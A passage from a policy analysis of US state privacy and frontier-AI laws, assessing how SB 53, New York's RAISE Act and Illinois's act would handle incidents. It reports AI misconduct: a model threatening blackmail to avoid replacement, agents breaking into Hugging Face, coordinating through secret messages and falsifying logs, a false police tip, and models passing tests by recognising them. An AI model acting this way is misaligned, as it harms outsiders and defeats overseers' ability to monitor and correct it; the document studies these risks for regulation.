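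Sony launched its Aibo robot dog in the US in 2018 but didn't sell it in Illinois. The dog recognises its owners' faces, which the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers. Because face recognition was central to the product, Sony would have needed written consent from everyone whose face the dog learned, including visitors. Google likewise withheld a feature that matched selfies to famous paintings from users in Illinois and Texas, and neither company lost much by keeping its product out.

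An AI developer could withhold a voice assistant from one state in the same way, but it would be much less willing to withdraw its main model from California. Withdrawing a product also protects residents only from that product, not from an agent that escapes a test elsewhere.

### What privacy law covers in AI

Privacy law applies to training data if the data identifies people. In August 2026, Apple, Meta and seven other technology companies faced lawsuits accusing them of using people's voice recordings to train AI without consent, according to *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (The American Bazaar, 2026). Consent can be a weak protection. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a claim under California law because the user had authorised Meta's use of his voice data. A separate case against Meta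 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) continues.

Much training data comes from public websites, and California's privacy act largely exempts publicly available information. Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, is stricter about faces, and Clearview was sued under it for making faceprints from publicly posted photos. Deletion is also difficult, because a developer can delete a recording from its files but may have to retrain the model to remove the recording's influence. A 2024 California law confirms that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, but doesn't explain how a developer should remove it.

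California also treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. If an assistant infers from a user's questions that she is pregnant, she can ask the company what it has inferred about her. But she has to know to ask, and a model can make such an inference during a conversation without anyone storing it.

Assistants that remember past conversations are easier to regulate because the memories are stored data, which users can ask to see or delete. People whom users talk about or meet with have less control over the data collected about them. A suit in Illinois alleges that Zoom's AI assistant collects meeting participants' voiceprints without the consent BIPA requires (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*).

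Deleting data can conflict with safety, because investigators need records such as an agent's notes to work out what it did. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August told it to keep its agents' notes. California's privacy act has exceptions for security and legal duties, but a state that wants developers to keep agent logs should say so explicitly.

### Automated decisions in California and Quebec

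California's new rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses such a system and, if asked, explain afterwards how it reached a decision, though it can withhold trade secrets. People can opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a qualified human instead, according to the law firm Coblentz.

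An earlier draft also covered technology that helps a person decide. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns that companies may now avoid the rules by having someone monitor the system in name only. To prevent this, the final rules require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, consider other information and have the authority to change the decision. But a reviewer can meet all these requirements and still defer to the machine, as many of the doctors in Qazi's experiment did.

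A business must also assess the risks before it uses personal data to train a system for these decisions. It must regularly send the agency information about its assessments and hand over the full reports on demand, according to FPF (2025), a privacy think tank. The power to demand the reports may be the most valuable part of the rules, because it lets officials see a company's reasoning before anyone has complained.

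Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's replacement for its repealed AI law takes effect on the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, so many companies will probably design one process for both.

Quebec has had comparable rules since September 2023. Under Law 25, the province's 2021 privacy reform, an organisation must tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing. On request, it must give the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and people can put their case to an employee who is able to review it. Quebec's rule applies more narrowly than California's, since any real human involvement exempts a decision, but the penalties are much higher. Fines can reach C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

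Quebec also requires organisations to notify its privacy commission at least 60 days before they start using a biometric database. In 2025 the commission stopped the grocery chain Metro from introducing face recognition to identify shoplifters without customers' express consent. Quebec could act before the system had scanned anyone, whereas Illinois residents could act against Clearview only after it held billions of faceprints.

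### How much this helps with alignment

Privacy law can limit what a misaligned agent is able to read, and so reduce the harm it does. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read about an engineer's affair in company emails and often threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. It could not have made that threat without access to the emails. California already requires businesses to limit their use of personal data to what is reasonably necessary, and a regulator could apply that principle to the data agents can access.

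The same limits could make it harder for a chatbot to exploit a user's weaknesses, though perhaps not by much. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring political arguments to the individual added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the model to persuade made far more difference, and privacy law barely regulates such training. A companion chatbot can also encourage dependence using only what the user tells it that day.

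Privacy rules don't address a model's aims. A coding agent could sabotage its successor's training without using personal data, and a developer could get valid consent for every item in a training set and still produce a misaligned model. Even after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, breach laws would put the duty to notify on the company that held the data, not on the developer whose models took it.

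Lawmakers have borrowed disclosure requirements from privacy law for frontier AI, but these requirements will be harder to apply there. A developer may not know that anything has gone wrong if its model passed its safety tests by recognising them, whereas a company that discovers its database was stolen knows what to report.

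## Disclosure, incident reporting and audit laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. All three rely mainly on disclosure. They require developers to write and publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report certain failures to the state. None of the laws limits how dangerous a model may be, and only the Illinois law requires an outside audit.

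### Who the laws cover and what they require

The laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little would not have those duties, however capable its model.

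Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the main terms of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315):

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
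| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Large developers, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

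A safety framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does in response. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

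Developers can publish the report on a new model on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see it beforehand. In the report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. Developers don't have to publish a report for a model that only their employees use.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

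California and Illinois also forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. In California, an employee who sues need only show that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. These protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a model sabotaging its tests would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

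### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the digest in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Mission Local reports that the bill also required annual outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

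Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". That objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, gave up the audits and the shutdown requirement to get SB 53 signed. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general write detailed rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the act's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt its recommendations.

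### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions there. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, published more details in late August. The agents had left secret messages for one another on a board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs. The investigators examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May.

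On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act lists four categories of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same ones:

| What a developer must report | Whether it happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury | No |
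| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Disputed |

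*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the deception category shortly after OpenAI's announcement, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They might simply have used every available means of completing the task. The exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the incident had injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

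The August findings, which METR and Redwood published after Snow testified, weaken that conclusion. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving whoever monitors them, and an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents is better evidence of danger than one agent's unexpected shortcut. California could now argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident within 15 days of discovering the false logs. OpenAI could still answer that stealing test answers falls far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

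Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's reporting rules covered models acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls, and the incident fits both descriptions. But SB 1047 required a report only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. Wiener has a better case on audits, because they would have taken place whether or not anything had gone wrong.

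Newsom's office replied that he had signed Wiener's later bill, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible for ordinary hacks, but in this case the company's own models carried out the intrusion.

Officials might not have learned much even from a mandatory report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want officials to learn how well the developer had secured the test, how long it took to detect and stop the agents, and whether anything similar had happened before. California's attorney general later obtained some more information by subpoena, but the emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53.

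### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is easier to classify. Nobody died, was injured or stole the model's weights, and the model did not deceive Anthropic, which had told it to invent tasks on random webpages. Haiku models are also Anthropic's smallest, so this one may not count as a frontier model. If it doesn't, the three laws encourage a report but don't require one.

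A deadline might not have helped either. The police did not hear about the tip for more than eleven weeks, while the states allow 15 days or 72 hours for incidents they do cover. But California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and Illinois's when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. A developer that checks its records slowly can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. The report would also have gone to a state emergency agency. These rules impose no general duty to warn the owner of a website that a model has interfered with, whereas privacy laws make a company notify the people whose data it has lost.

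Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would also report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, even if it caused no harm. The rule would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Philadelphia tip.

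It would also produce many more reports. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. If one in 10,000 of those described a reportable event, Anthropic alone would send the state more than 500 reports a year. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports and, in an emergency, send a brief notice first and a full account once they had dealt with the problem. They also want states to pass the information on to people who can use it. SB 53 allows officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but it strictly limits access to the internal-use summaries, which makes those harder to share.

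Illinois's governor signed the state's act on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as an emerging common model for state regulation. Consistent rules make compliance cheaper, but the other states copied California's definition of an incident before a case like the break-in had tested it.

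### What California did next

OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53 after the break-in. In September Newsom signed two bills that were already before the legislature. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes rules for the auditors but no requirement that developers hire one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that developers must now undergo audits.

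Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave a state agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until December 2027 to carry out its first duties under AB 1405. The State of California also asked for advice by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organisations inside large developers' labs
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks and risk reports
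- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that Newsom had vetoed the kill switch two years earlier.

The recommendations, published on 18 November, went further than his questions. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent organisations would test models during training and development as well as after deployment. Developers would need verified shutdown procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

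On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills that had not yet passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) mentions a proposal by state senator Josh Becker to pace AI development and one by state senator Jerry McNerney to require safety standards and evaluations. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the November report a starting point and promised independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

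These measures differ a great deal in legal force:

| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | A statute that binds frontier developers |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Statutes, but the state is still setting up the systems they create |
| The September order | Binds state agencies only |
| The November recommendations | None |
| The Becker and McNerney proposals | None unless they become law |

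A governor's orders rest on authority over the executive branch. A governor can order state employees to write criteria or prepare advice, but can't order OpenAI to install a kill switch. The legislature would have to require that by statute, under the state's police power. For now, SB 53 is the only measure in the table that directly regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Weaknesses of the Illinois audit

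From January 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

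An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly placed some plants in a different system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to plants at random, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Illinois could try something similar, because it will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, but the legislature would have to let it spend such fees on auditors.

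Pollution auditors at least had a number to check, but there are no settled standards for auditing the safety of a frontier model. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and they mostly check whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. Suppose one company promises to stop training if a model sabotages more than 1% of its safety tests, while another promises to "respond appropriately" to sabotage. The second company is much more likely to pass its audit, even if the first is safer.

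A regulator could fix this by defining what counts as an adequate framework, but Illinois gave its emergency management agency no general power to make rules. The agency can design forms and, from 2029, recommend changes to the act. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can adopt regulations only to accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own. By contrast, California's DMV could set new mileage minimums for driverless cars without a new statute.

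Auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents, but a developer can stop them from taking notes or removing copies. The state receives a redacted report. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The $3 million maximum for each later violation is about half an hour's revenue. A company that expected a critical audit might therefore prefer to pay the maximum fine for a first violation. Developers may worry more about the findings being published, particularly if customers or insurers read them.

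### Whether states have the expertise

Bullock doubts that any state agency can write technical rules as well as the US Commerce Department. Arnold and Llerena think that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security questions. The first months of SB 53 give some support to these doubts. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

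The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) is more optimistic about what California can do, arguing that the state doesn't have to know more about AI than the developers do. Under SB 53 the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. California then makes more limited decisions, such as how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. What it learns can inform later laws, including federal ones. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

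This answers Bullock well on disclosure. A state needs much less expertise to notice that a company has skipped a promised test than to decide which tests it should run. Comparing the states with a Commerce Department that regulates frontier developers is also misleading, because Congress has not given the department that job. The federal review process that President Trump created in June is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins.

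Bullock's argument is stronger against California's November recommendations, under which the state would write baseline safety standards for all AI developers. He thinks states do this kind of work badly. Verification organisations could supply some of the expertise, but officials would still have to decide which ones are competent.

California can attract experts but faces strong competition for them, as the careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report show. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI. Illinois's fees would let it hire staff without competing for money in the state budget, but they may not be enough to match the companies' salaries.

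### Misalignment and loss of control before release

Among the regular reports that SB 53 requires, only the summaries of risk from internal use are likely to describe a dangerous model before its release. They cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so a developer that looks for fewer problems has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn about this incentive and want minimum requirements for the assessments. Developers must also explain in their own frameworks how they manage internal risks, and the state can penalise them for ignoring those frameworks. This offers some protection, although each developer decides how demanding its framework is.

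Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face within about two months. A developer reporting every three months could have sent one summary just before noticing the activity and the next after the attack was over.

Disclosure is better at exposing careless testing than a model that hides its aims. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test, left an agent unsupervised or ignored an alert. But if the developer ran every test and the model passed by recognising them, the summary and the audit would be accurate and still give false reassurance. An employee who notices something odd might be more likely to expose the problem, if whistleblower rules cover them.

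Verification organisations inside the labs could examine raw logs instead of summaries and alert the state within hours. This would make a power to order a shutdown more useful, though still slow compared with how fast an AI agent can act. A shutdown order wouldn't help if a model had copied its weights to a computer that the developer doesn't control.

A cap on recursive self-improvement is the most interesting of California's proposals for misalignment because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the misalignment. If people have to do or check more of the work on each new model, a misaligned model has fewer chances to corrupt its successor. The state would have to decide how much of that work AI may do and measure it at companies that already run tens of thousands of agents. A cap would also regulate development directly, so it would be more exposed to federal preemption and Commerce Clause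 challenges than a duty to publish a safety plan. California does not yet have the power to impose a cap. The state will usually learn about a misaligned model only if the developer notices the problem and reports it, unless a whistleblower comes forward or the model attacks someone outside the company.
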